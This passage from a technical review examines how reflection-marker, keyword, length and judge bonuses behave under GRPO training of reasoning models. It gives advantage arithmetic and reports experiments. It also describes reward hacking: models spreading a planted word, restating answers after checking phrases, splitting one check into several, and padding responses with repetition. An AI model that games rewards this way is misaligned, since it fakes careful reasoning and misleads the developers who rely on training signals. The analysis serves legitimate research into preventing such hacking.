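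Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 51.3% on OlympiadBench with this method. Across five models and six benchmarks, the method beat the same training without the judge in 28 of 30 comparisons. Tan and colleagues also replaced the judge's score with other signals in matched runs of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives accuracy on OlympiadBench.

| Signal added to the outcome advantage | Peak (%) | Step 1,090 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
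| None | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score, correct responses only | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random three-level score, correct responses only | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Length, correct responses only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, all responses | 43.1 | 1.7 |

The judge's score evidently carried information that random scores and length did not. The last two rows are also a fairly direct test of a correctness gate, and a cleaner one than Verma's. Rewarding length in every response made accuracy collapse, but rewarding it only in correct responses did not.

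### Whether the extra checks are useful

The training also made the model check its work more often. On OlympiadBench problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO model's responses contained explicit verification steps, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on the outcome reward. Tan and colleagues call this a self-verification habit and attribute it to the judge giving higher scores to responses that include verification.

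Their evidence on the judge is weak. Across 332 correct responses to MATH-500 problems, the judge's average score was 0.88 for those with a verification phrase and 0.84 for those without. Human annotators who couldn't see the judge's scores averaged 0.86 and 0.83. The judge's gap is small and only slightly larger than the annotators', and solutions with a check may be better written in other respects. The responses also came from Qwen2.5-7B before any of this training, when the model had no incentive to add a check to raise the judge's score. As with the correlated proxies that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, agreement between judge and humans at that stage may not last once a model trains against the judge.

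The habit is arguably a good one. One problem is to find $x$ such that $\log_2(\log_2(2x - 2)) = 2$. Both models find $x = 9$, but only the PAPO model substitutes it back, getting $\log_2 16 = 4$ and $\log_2 4 = 2$. This check is a real one, because it would have exposed an arithmetic slip. Careful testing did affect the result on another problem, which is to count the pairs of positive integers that satisfy $x^2 - 8x + y^2 + 4y = 5$. The model trained on the outcome reward finds $(1, 2)$ but discards it, falsely claiming that 1 isn't a positive integer in this context. The PAPO model tests all twelve integer candidates and keeps the four valid ones.

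But that second example shows care in the working rather than a check added after an answer. The 47.7% figure is also weak evidence on whether the added checks matter, because it covers only problems that both models solved. On those problems, the other model reached the same right answers while checking less than half as often. Tan and colleagues do not separate corrective checks from confirmatory ones or say how they identified a verification step. By step 1,080 the PAPO model's responses had also grown to about 4,600 tokens, so they may contain more checks simply because they are longer. The gain in accuracy could come from better derivations, with the model adding checks only because the judge rewards complete solutions. Removing the checks from the responses and measuring accuracy again would help decide between these explanations.

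A correctness gate can't establish whether a verification step was useful, because it depends only on the answer. If two responses both reach $x = 9$ and only one substitutes it back, both pass the gate, but only the longer one gets a verification bonus, even though its answer was already right. If the scorer is lenient, a response that only states "substituting $x = 9$ confirms the solution" gets the same bonus. On easy questions where every response is correct, all of them pass the gate, so the bonus alone determines which ones training favours.

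A gate also does not guarantee that accuracy will be maintained. In the matched runs, rewarding length only in correct responses avoided the collapse, but accuracy still fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, below the 43.0% reached with the outcome reward alone. Wrong responses earned no length bonus in that run, so the damage came from which correct responses the bonus favoured.

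## How training inflates the markers

The size of a bonus has less effect than one might expect on how strongly it favours one correct response over another, because GRPO rescales the rewards for each question before using them. The capped bonus that Chen and colleagues tried adds 0.05 per keyword, up to 20 keywords, to a score of +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one.

### When every answer is right

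Suppose a model gives four correct responses to a question, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 keywords. Their rewards are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. The group-relative advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. With an outcome reward alone, the model would learn nothing from the question. Instead, it learns to write more like the response with 8 keywords and less like the one with 2.

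A developer worried about this might cut the bonus to 0.005 per keyword. The rewards become 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation also shrinks tenfold. Let $C$ be the correctness score that all the responses share, $w$ the value of a keyword and $k_i$ the number of keywords in response $i$. Below the cap, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(C + w k_i) - (C + w\bar{k})}{w\,\mathrm{std}(k)} = \frac{k_i - \bar{k}}{\mathrm{std}(k)}$$

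where $\bar{k}$ is the mean number of keywords. Both $C$ and $w$ cancel. In practice, developers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. With the constant of 0.0001 in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on combining several rewards, the tenfold cut lowers the top advantage from 1.34 to 1.33. It would take a cut of more than a thousandfold to halve it.

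Because $C$ also cancels, four wrong responses with those same keyword counts get the same four advantages. If all four of a model's responses to a problem are wrong, training still teaches it to use more keywords.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so training also favours the other words in the 8-keyword response. Most differences between it and the 2-keyword response are accidental and average out over many questions, but the favoured response has more keywords every time. Training therefore makes the keywords more common, along with anything that tends to accompany them, including extra length.

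### When some answers are wrong

The bonus matters much less when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose two correct responses have 2 keywords each and two wrong ones have 18 each. The correct responses earn 1.1 and the wrong ones −0.1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with no bonus. Since the wrong responses contain most of the keywords, training on this question makes keywords less likely, even though each one earned a reward.

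The bonus still has some effect among responses with the same result. If one right and one wrong response have 2 keywords each, and another right and wrong response have 8 each, the two right ones get advantages of 0.84 and 1.14, so the six extra keywords add 0.30. If all four responses were right, with the same keyword counts, the advantages would be −1 and +1, so the six extra keywords would add 2. Cutting the bonus tenfold reduces the 0.30 to 0.03 but leaves the 2 unchanged. A smaller bonus therefore reduces the effect of keywords only in groups with mixed results, where it was already weak.

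The difference comes from the denominator. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that when GRPO adds several rewards together, the variance of the sum sets the scale of the advantages, and a reward with a large scale can dominate that variance. In the last mixed group, correctness contributes about 98% of the variance. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also finds that GRPO gives the most weight to whichever reward varies most, and warns that this makes the algorithm prone to reward hacking. With a keyword bonus, this bias helps as long as correctness varies, but once every answer is right or every answer is wrong, only the keywords vary.

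One reward can also outweigh another in actual training. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a voting score between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty, which has a different scale. When the researchers added the two before normalizing, the certainty reward dominated the updates by about a factor of ten, and accuracy fell.

The pressure to add keywords should be strongest when all the answers to a question receive the same outcome reward, which is common. Deng and colleagues sampled four responses per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 8,000 tokens. All four were right for 46.5% of the questions, and none was right for about 26%. For nearly three quarters of the questions, the model would learn nothing from an outcome reward alone, and a keyword bonus would determine the whole update.

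Larger groups help for a while because they are less likely to contain only correct responses. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, four responses are all correct about 66% of the time, but 16 are all correct only about 19% of the time. At a 99% success rate, those figures rise to 96% and 85%. The pressure to add keywords is already higher in a nearly uniform group than in an evenly split one. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, six more keywords are worth about 0.6, roughly twice as much as when half are correct.

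The balance should therefore shift toward the keyword bonus during training. When Tan and colleagues trained on the outcome reward alone, a growing share of responses carried no signal, so a keyword bonus in that run would have gained influence as the model improved. Chen and colleagues removed questions that another model always failed or solved too often, which reduces uniform groups at the start of training. But some of the remaining questions may become easy later, and a filter applied only once can't remove them.

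Deng and colleagues combined their density floor with a length reward, so correct responses to an easy question can still earn different rewards based on length as well as markers. If all the answers are wrong, their refined length reward gives every response 0, and the floor alone determines the advantages. Even then, the floor has no effect if every response is above it.

### Changing the update

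Developers have proposed several changes to GRPO that alter this arithmetic, mostly for other reasons. The simplest is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* recommends this as part of an algorithm called Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A marker bonus makes that problem worse, since questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, which would otherwise have no weight, now get full weight.

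Without the division, the four correct responses get advantages of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Cutting the bonus tenfold makes these ten times smaller, so developers can limit the pressure by choosing a small bonus. But even a small bonus pushes the model in the same direction on every easy question. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so if nearly every question has become easy, small advantages may still change the model at close to the usual speed.

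Another option is to discard the uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, drops questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and samples others to replace them. This removes the groups where the bonus has the strongest effect, but the bonus still has a weaker effect in mixed groups. The method works only if the filter is based on correctness. A filter that drops groups with equal total rewards would keep the four correct responses above, because the bonus has made their rewards unequal.

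A third change is to normalize each reward separately. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes across the whole batch. This is meant to preserve differences between rewards that GRPO loses by adding them first. With a marker bonus, it can be worse than adding them first. In the mixed group with 2 keywords in each right answer and 18 in each wrong one, each right answer gets +1 for correctness and −1 for keywords after normalization. If the two rewards have equal weights, these cancel, and the model no longer learns to prefer the right answers.

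The weights have more effect under GDPO because it applies them after normalizing within the group. The table compares the four versions, using the original STILL-3 bonus for the first three and equal weights for GDPO. The GDPO values are from before the final step, which rescales the whole batch together.

| Update | Top advantage, all four right | Same, bonus weight cut tenfold | Advantage of right answers, mixed group |
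|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| No division by standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.60 |
| GRPO, dropping uniform groups | None | None | 1.00 |
| GDPO | 1.34 | 0.134 | 0.00 |

If the keyword weight were cut tenfold, GDPO would give the right answers in the mixed group an advantage of 0.9. Developers who normalize each reward separately therefore have to keep that weight low, but lowering it helps little on easy questions under ordinary GRPO.

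### What happens at the cap

The pressure to add keywords ends once every response in a group has reached the cap. Four correct responses with 25, 30, 40 and 60 keywords all earn 2 under the STILL-3 bonus, so their advantages are 0.

A distilled reasoning model may start training above a cap of 20 markers. At the marker rate that Deng and colleagues measured, their 7-billion-parameter model's average response of 5,064 tokens has about 50. This average combines very different results for easy and hard problems, as their figures for each test set show. The last column is the average length divided by the average gap between markers.

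| Test set | Tokens per response | Tokens between markers | Markers per response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 1,344 | 105 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 3,893 | 108 | 36 |
| Gaokao23 | 3,785 | 91 | 42 |
| AMC 2023 | 5,840 | 103 | 57 |
| AIME 2024 | 10,460 | 85 | 123 |

These counts only approximate what the STILL-3 bonus would count in the same text, because the two word lists differ and Deng and colleagues merge markers that occur close together. The STILL-3 count could be higher or lower, but it would have to be much lower to bring AIME responses below the cap.

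For such a model, the bonus would mostly affect grade-school problems. The model solves about 92% of GSM8K, so if every problem were equally hard, four sampled answers would all be right about 71% of the time. Uneven difficulty makes that share higher. Keywords therefore still add to the reward largely on problems where nothing else distinguishes the responses.

Normalization also makes the last few keywords below the cap surprisingly valuable. If three correct responses reach the cap and a fourth has 19 keywords, the rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.95. The fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as it would get with no keywords. Judging from the formula alone, one would expect training to push the typical count somewhat past 20, so that few responses fall short by chance.

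A keyword bonus would have more room to act on a base model. Before the STILL-3-Zero run, Qwen2.5-32B wrote short responses and solved only 2.08% of AIME 2024. At that rate, 16 sampled answers to an AIME problem would all be wrong at least 71% of the time. A keyword bonus would then have favoured the wrong answers with the most keywords, so it would have affected hard problems as well. Chen and colleagues compared their bonuses on a fine-tuned model, so their result can't rule out this effect in a base model.

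### How quickly a rewarded word spreads

The arithmetic shows which way training pushes a model, but not how fast. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that provides tools for training models, measured the speed by rewarding a model for using an arbitrary word. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for up to 100 steps. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for following the prompt's instructions and a hidden score, which was 1 if the response contained the word and 0 otherwise. The prompts never mentioned the hidden score.

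In the first experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of responses at the start and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and took 18 steps to reach half, "ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44, and "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with ancient forests, started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

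Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows this kind of hacking but doesn't prevent it. This fits how the updates work, since a word can't be rewarded until the model writes it. With 128 responses per step, a word that appears in 0.16% of responses turns up about once in five steps. When it does, the update can be large. Under GRPO, if one of 16 otherwise equal responses contains the rewarded word, that response gets an advantage of +3.87.

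The exact relationship between frequency and speed is less certain. Prime Intellect estimates that each doubling of the starting frequency saves three to five steps when that frequency is above about 1%, and that the relationship flattens below that. Yet "Tuesday" started at half the frequency of "copper" and took more than twice as long. All the starting frequencies match whole-number counts out of 640 responses. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" had appeared once, twice and three times, which is too few to rank them reliably.

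A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of uniform groups. The researchers rewarded the model for using the word "silver" in short texts that had to follow rules, such as having no commas and exactly five sentences. They kept the prompt the same but changed how they scored the rules.

| How the visible score worked | What happened to it | Steps until half of responses had "silver" |
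|---|---|---:|
| Pass every rule | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest rule | At 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | At 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. This is what the arithmetic predicts for questions that are always wrong, always right or in between. But the evidence is thin, because the two versions with steady improvement differ by 19 steps, more than the gap between one of them and either of the very easy versions. Differences of a few steps may also be chance, since an apparently equivalent run elsewhere in the write-up took 64 steps instead of 58.

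The training curves also show that the pressure to use the word ends once all the responses contain it. In every run where the word took over, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of when "silver" first appeared in more than half of the responses, then fell back to 0. This is because a yes-or-no reward varies most when half the responses earn it and not at all when they all do. The pressure from a reward that counts keywords would last longer, because a response that already contains "wait" can earn more by repeating it. Prime Intellect leaves such graded rewards for future work.

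The step counts themselves won't carry over to a reasoning model. Prime Intellect used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the rate Chen and colleagues used for STILL-3-Zero-32B, and its texts were only a few sentences long. Reflection markers also start at a very different frequency. A distilled model already writes "wait" in most long responses, so rewarding its presence would change little. In a base model that almost never writes it, the same reward would take effect slowly at first, because the model would have to produce the word by chance before it could be rewarded.

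A prompt can shorten that search. The detailed prompt that Chen and colleagues recommend can make words such as "wait" common before any reward acts on them. Even a prompt that discourages a word may have this effect. When Prime Intellect told the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals or metallic colours, use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41 instead of 64, and a 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller change in the same direction. The researchers suspect that naming the topic made related words more likely, even though the prompt prohibited it. That is only a guess, because each condition was run once, but an instruction not to overuse "wait" could conceivably make the word more common too.

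Training can make some words more common without changing the rest of the text much. When the model learned to include "Tuesday", nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, apparently because the model was writing different kinds of story. Learning to include "copper" caused almost no such change, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. "But" and "wait" are more like "copper" because they fit almost anywhere in a mathematical solution, so tracking other words may not reveal that training has inflated them.

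### The cheapest ways to earn a bonus

The simplest way to game these bonuses is to insert a rewarded keyword. A bonus for verification steps takes slightly more text, because the model has to write something that looks like a step. It can restate its answer after "let me verify" or split one check into several. For example, to check $x = 4$ as a solution to $2x + 3 = 11$, it could calculate $2 \times 4 = 8$ under one heading, calculate $8 + 3 = 11$ under a second and write "both sides agree" under a third. A program that counts verification steps would count this single check as three.

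These tactics have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| What the model writes | What it earns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed words added to unchanged reasoning | Keyword count or density | Prime Intellect observed a planted word spreading in short prose; neither Chen and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report it in mathematics |
| The same answer restated after a checking phrase | Keywords, or a count of checks | Deng and colleagues show repeated reflection in a model with no marker bonus; no run here shows a bonus increasing it |
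| One check split into several | A count of steps or tagged passages | Argument only |
| The same derivation or tool call repeated | A count of checks or calls | Verma saw redundant searches, but without a reward for searching |
| More explicit checks for a judge to read | The judge's score | Tan and colleagues saw checks become more common, but not whether they were empty |

Restating the answer may be the most likely of these in a distilled reasoning model, even though adding bare words takes fewer tokens. Training can only strengthen what the model already produces, and Deng and colleagues print a response to a grade-school problem in which their model reflects eight times before finishing. They also observe that such reflections often end by restating the answer. If each of the eight began with "wait", the STILL-3 bonus would add 0.4 in total, and the model could earn it without discovering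 anything new.

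## Why responses grow longer

Each of those eight reflections adds text, so a marker bonus can lengthen responses even though its formula doesn't include length. Responses can also grow longer because the reward directly favors length or because the training loss treats long and short responses differently. A rising length curve looks much the same in all three cases.

### Bare words and whole passages

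Twenty reflection markers take up about 20 tokens on their own. Deng and colleagues measured one marker per 98 tokens in a distilled model, and at that rate a response with twenty markers would be about 2,000 tokens long. The STILL-3 bonus is 1 in both cases.

A model that already reflects is more likely to follow a keyword such as "wait" with a long passage of reasoning. Training may make "wait" more common, but the text after it still depends on what the model already tends to write, and a distilled reasoning model usually goes on to re-derive something. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the internal activity that precedes "wait", output became shorter, which suggests that the word and the passage tend to occur together. The bonus is the same with or without the passage, so it gives the model no incentive to drop it.

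Suppose a response has 10 markers in 1,000 tokens. The table shows how several edits change its STILL-3 bonus and its marker density.

| Edit | Total tokens | Change in STILL-3 bonus | Tokens per marker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Add a bare "wait" | 1,001 | +0.05 | 91 |
| Add a 100-token recheck with one marker | 1,100 | +0.05 | 100 |
| Add a 200-token recheck with one marker | 1,200 | +0.05 | 109 |
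| Cut 200 tokens of working without markers | 800 | 0 | 80 |

A density bonus would add no reward for the 100-token recheck and would penalize the 200-token one. It favours longer responses only when the added text has more markers per token than the rest. The density floor that Deng and colleagues tried lengthened responses, but only compared with training on a reward for brevity alone.

If marker density stays constant, a count bonus works as a length reward. At one marker per 98 tokens, the STILL-3 bonus adds about 0.0005 per token. Until the response reaches the cap, this rate is ten times that of the STILL-3 length reward in a 20,000-token window.

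### How the loss affects length

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its length. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, training pushes each token down by 0.002 in a 500-token response but by only 0.0005 in a 2,000-token one. If two right responses have equal advantages, training pushes the tokens of the shorter one up more. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) credits Liu and colleagues with identifying this bias. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training questions should lengthen responses, because they produce more wrong answers.

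The measured effects are modest. *R²PO* (2026) tested a model on 100 grade-school problems before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong responses were longer than right ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base under GRPO. But in *R²PO*, wrong answers were already longer before training, so only the 14-token growth could come from the loss.

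*RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested the explanation with a related fine-tuning method. Training on both right and wrong answers produced longer responses than training on right answers alone. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has little effect in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance. It has more effect in GSPO, a variant that compares old and new probabilities for whole responses. Right answers dominate the updates in GSPO, so responses become shorter.

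A marker bonus changes which responses get negative advantages. Suppose two correct responses have the same marker density, one with 5 markers in 500 tokens and the other with 20 in 2,000. A count bonus gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If each response's advantage is divided by its length, the pushes on markers cancel, since 5 × 0.002 equals 20 × 0.0005. But training discourages stopping at token 500 four times as strongly as it encourages stopping at token 2,000. By this rough tally, the model learns to write longer responses without using markers more densely. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token here the same size of push. The longer response then has four times the total influence, so a count bonus still favours length.

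Responses can also grow without a bonus for reflection markers. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models' responses grew past a 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell. The extra text may not be reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a run without a length penalty produced rapidly growing answer sections, while the thinking sections stayed about the same length. Researchers therefore need to compare a run that uses the bonus with a matching run that doesn't before they can attribute longer responses to the bonus.

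### Paying for length directly

The closest controlled cases are experiments that reward length. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, tried the simplest such reward on Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model received 1 point for a correct answer, 1 point for the right format, and 0.001 points for each additional token. Its responses became much longer, but its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial and visual questions, stayed roughly the same.

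In one example the group published, the model is asked where a giraffe is in relation to a person. It writes that the person is not directly above the giraffe, then that the person is not directly below it, and continues with similar statements until it reaches the token limit. This resembles a process of elimination, but the model never answers. Not answering loses it 2 points, and at 0.001 per token it would need 2,000 tokens to recover them. The limit in the group's main run was 700. If the same limit applied here, the model had probably become less likely to stop in general, even where stopping would have earned a higher reward.

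Training the same model without the length reward produced short, generic reasoning but still raised accuracy from 55.6% to 66.0%, so this model's improvement did not depend on longer responses.

Yeo and colleagues designed a more careful reward, which favours short right answers and long wrong ones:

$$R(L) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward changes smoothly with the response's length $L$, from $r_0$ at zero length to $r_L$ at the limit $L_{\max}$. Right and wrong answers have separate values of $r_0$ and $r_L$. In one set of runs, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 toward 1 as the response grew longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 toward 0. A response that hit the limit earned −10.

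With these values, stretching a wrong answer from a quarter of the limit to three quarters raises its reward from about −8.5 to −1.5. Doing the same to a right answer lowers its reward from about 1.85 to 1.15. The gain is ten times the loss, so even if the extra length never improves the answer, it raises the expected reward unless the model is right more than about 91% of the time. The aim was to give the model more time on questions it was likely to fail, but the reward counts filler the same as useful working.

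Training the Llama model was more stable with the cosine reward than with the plain reward for correctness, and scores on other tests improved. With enough training, though, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, while the word "alternatively," became rarer. Yeo and colleagues count that word to estimate how often the model tries another approach, and they interpret the repetition and the decline together as reward hacking. Longer responses therefore don't necessarily contain more reflection markers.

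One remedy was a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of $N$ tokens. A program checks whether each sequence has appeared earlier in the response and, if it has, gives every token in the repeated sequence a penalty $P$. In one set of experiments, $N$ was 40 and $P$ was −0.05, so copying a 100-token passage would lower the reward by 5 points. The penalty shortened responses and improved scores on other tests, but it catches only exact copies of at least 40 tokens. A model could still repeat a short "let me verify, the answer is 9" between other passages, or paraphrase the whole derivation, without triggering it.

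Another of their experiments made the word "alternatively" more common and lowered accuracy. They changed the discount factor, which reduces a reward for each token between an action and the end of the response. At 0.99, the credit for a right answer halves about every 69 tokens, so early steps receive almost none. The model then quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. With this discount on both the correctness reward and the repetition penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, below the 50.4% from before reinforcement learning. With no discount on the correctness reward and a discount factor of 0.999 on the repetition penalty, accuracy reached 58.0%.

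These are 2025 results on small models, and later work partly revises them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, encourage length only when the answer is wrong, and only up to a target:

$$R_{\text{len}} = -\eta\,\max(0,\ L_{\text{target}} - L)$$

The target is the length of the initial model's response to that question plus a fixed increment, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. Correct answers get no length term. Another penalty discourages the model from repeating short token sequences too often. Across Qwen3 and Llama models, the combined method improved results by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others. A limited reward for length can accompany better accuracy, but these averages don't separate the effect of the length reward from the effect of the repetition penalty.

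Wang and colleagues also report that ordinary GRPO fills added length with repetition, citing a fall in the proportion of distinct token sequences as responses grow. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any longer text on one problem will reuse more of its phrases. They found that directly rewarding the number of distinct sequences also led to reward hacking, so they reward length and penalize repetition instead.

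### A length reward that worked without answers

The best evidence for length rewards comes from training that gives the model no feedback on whether its answer is right. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point if the final answer is in the required box and is valid mathematics. It adds a length reward that rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response with a format error can't earn a positive total.

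The table shows average accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another set of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
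| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the format reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it alone accounts for 15.0 of the 20.2 points gained. Adding the length reward helped every model, by 0.1 to 5.3 points, and the combination beat the outcome reward for three of the six. More than half of the 7B model's lead over the same model trained on the outcome reward comes from AIME 2024, where it solved two more of the 30 problems. Xin and colleagues conclude that training draws out abilities the base model already has, and they expect little benefit for weak models.

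Words that they class as reflective also became more common, especially on hard problems, although no reward mentioned them. Their list includes "since" and "step" along with "wait" and "verify", so the increase may partly reflect fuller solutions. They acknowledge that more reflective words don't necessarily mean better performance, as one response they print shows. In the problem, two ways of reassigning dogs between two walkers would lead to the same ratio of pay. The model compares each new ratio with the original one and gets $x = 0$, which the problem rules out. It then writes that it will solve the problem "step by step again", repeats the same equation and gets 0 again. Setting the two new ratios equal would have given $x = 5$.

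The downturn past the halfway point seems essential. When Xin and colleagues moved the peak to the maximum length, responses quickly approached the limit and the model ran out of room. With the peak at a tenth of the maximum, responses kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an early rise. Peaks between 40% and 80% of the maximum gave similar accuracy, from 55.4% to 57.4%.

### Running out of room

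A response that reaches the token limit before giving its answer usually counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was good. Xin and colleagues list earlier results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, which averaged 32.1% on their three tests with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 63.3% with 8,000. A higher limit may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost in a run that produces very long responses.

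They also retried the length reward from the STILL-3 experiments, which adds the fraction of the window used to the correctness score. By step 54, 52.9% of responses hit the limit, so accuracy could not exceed about 47.1% even if every finished answer were right. This supports Chen and colleagues' finding that a smaller share of responses finished as responses grew longer, and it adds a measured rate.

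The length limit can discourage longer responses, because unfinished ones lose the points for a right answer. Yeo and colleagues saw some correction in their runs with the plain reward, where the share of responses over the limit levelled off below 100%. But on hard questions, a length bonus can favour unfinished responses. In the STILL-3 scheme, a wrong answer that stops halfway through the window earns −0.5, and one that runs out of room earns 0. If no response in the group is right, training favours the one that never finished. As more responses run out of room, more groups contain no right answer, which strengthens the effect. A keyword bonus capped at 20 keywords avoids this once responses reach the cap. Verma's search agent also ended up writing to the limit, and doubling the limit only delayed the collapse.

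Cutting a response short lowers accuracy even if the model still gets to answer. Deng and colleagues removed the last part of a distilled model's thinking and then had the model give a final answer. Keeping 90% of the thinking lowered average accuracy from 80.4% to 78.3%, and keeping 70% lowered it to 71.1%. On AIME 2024, keeping 70% lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 33.3%. During training, the model does not get to give a final answer after its response is cut off.

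### Length with the plan held fixed

If responses do finish, their extra length might still improve the answers. Simply comparing the accuracy of long and short responses is misleading because hard problems produce both longer responses and more mistakes. For example, *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* reports that accuracy declines as the number of reflection tokens rises, but also that responses to more complex problems contain more of these tokens.

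Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed much of this confusion. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired a shorter response with one at least 1.5 times as long from the same model. Both responses had to follow the same plan, as judged by a language model that saw them with the numbers hidden. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the correlation between length and accuracy was about −0.25 before this matching and nearly disappeared after it.

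The table gives the accuracy of the longer responses minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column repeats the comparison with a different judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Models | Difference | With the second judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.005 (−0.010 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | +0.019 (+0.010 to +0.027) | +0.032 (+0.022 to +0.043) |
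| Models without reasoning training | +0.004 (−0.016 to +0.023) | −0.024 (−0.046 to −0.002) |

For the 13 independently trained reasoning models in the main comparison, the difference is half a percentage point in favour of the shorter responses. The DeepSeek distilled models are an exception, which matters here because Deng and colleagues tested their density floor on one of them. On GSM8K, length also helped some models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 4.6 for Qwen3-0.6B with its thinking mode off. On MATH-500, the two judges' results conflict for the models without reasoning training.

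Requiring the longer and shorter responses to follow the same plan may leave out one way in which length helps. If a model notices that its approach has failed and tries another, the longer response follows a different plan. The result therefore applies to spending more words on one approach, as a model does when it restates its answer to collect a marker bonus.

Wang and Reid also examined the extra text in longer responses, using a labeller that didn't know which answers were right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer response won than when it lost. Passages that verified a result were more common when it won, both for the DeepSeek distilled models and for the independently trained ones. In a separate test, they padded short reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning, and accuracy stayed close to that of the short version. Fuller reasoning of similar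 length scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version, depending on the model.

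## How often extra checks change the answer

A marker bonus makes a model do more of the checking it already does, so the bonus is only as useful as that checking. In current reasoning models, most checks don't change the answer.

### First answers and final answers

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the first and final answers in responses to five sets of mathematics problems, using 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models. A language model picked out every line that stated a possible answer, and a rule-based program judged each of these candidate answers right or wrong. The paper counts everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

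More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory. Corrective reflections, which replaced a wrong candidate with a right one, usually made up less than 2%. The table gives averages over the five sets, with the last column calculated from the average token counts.

| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens after first answer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 20 |
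| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 15 |
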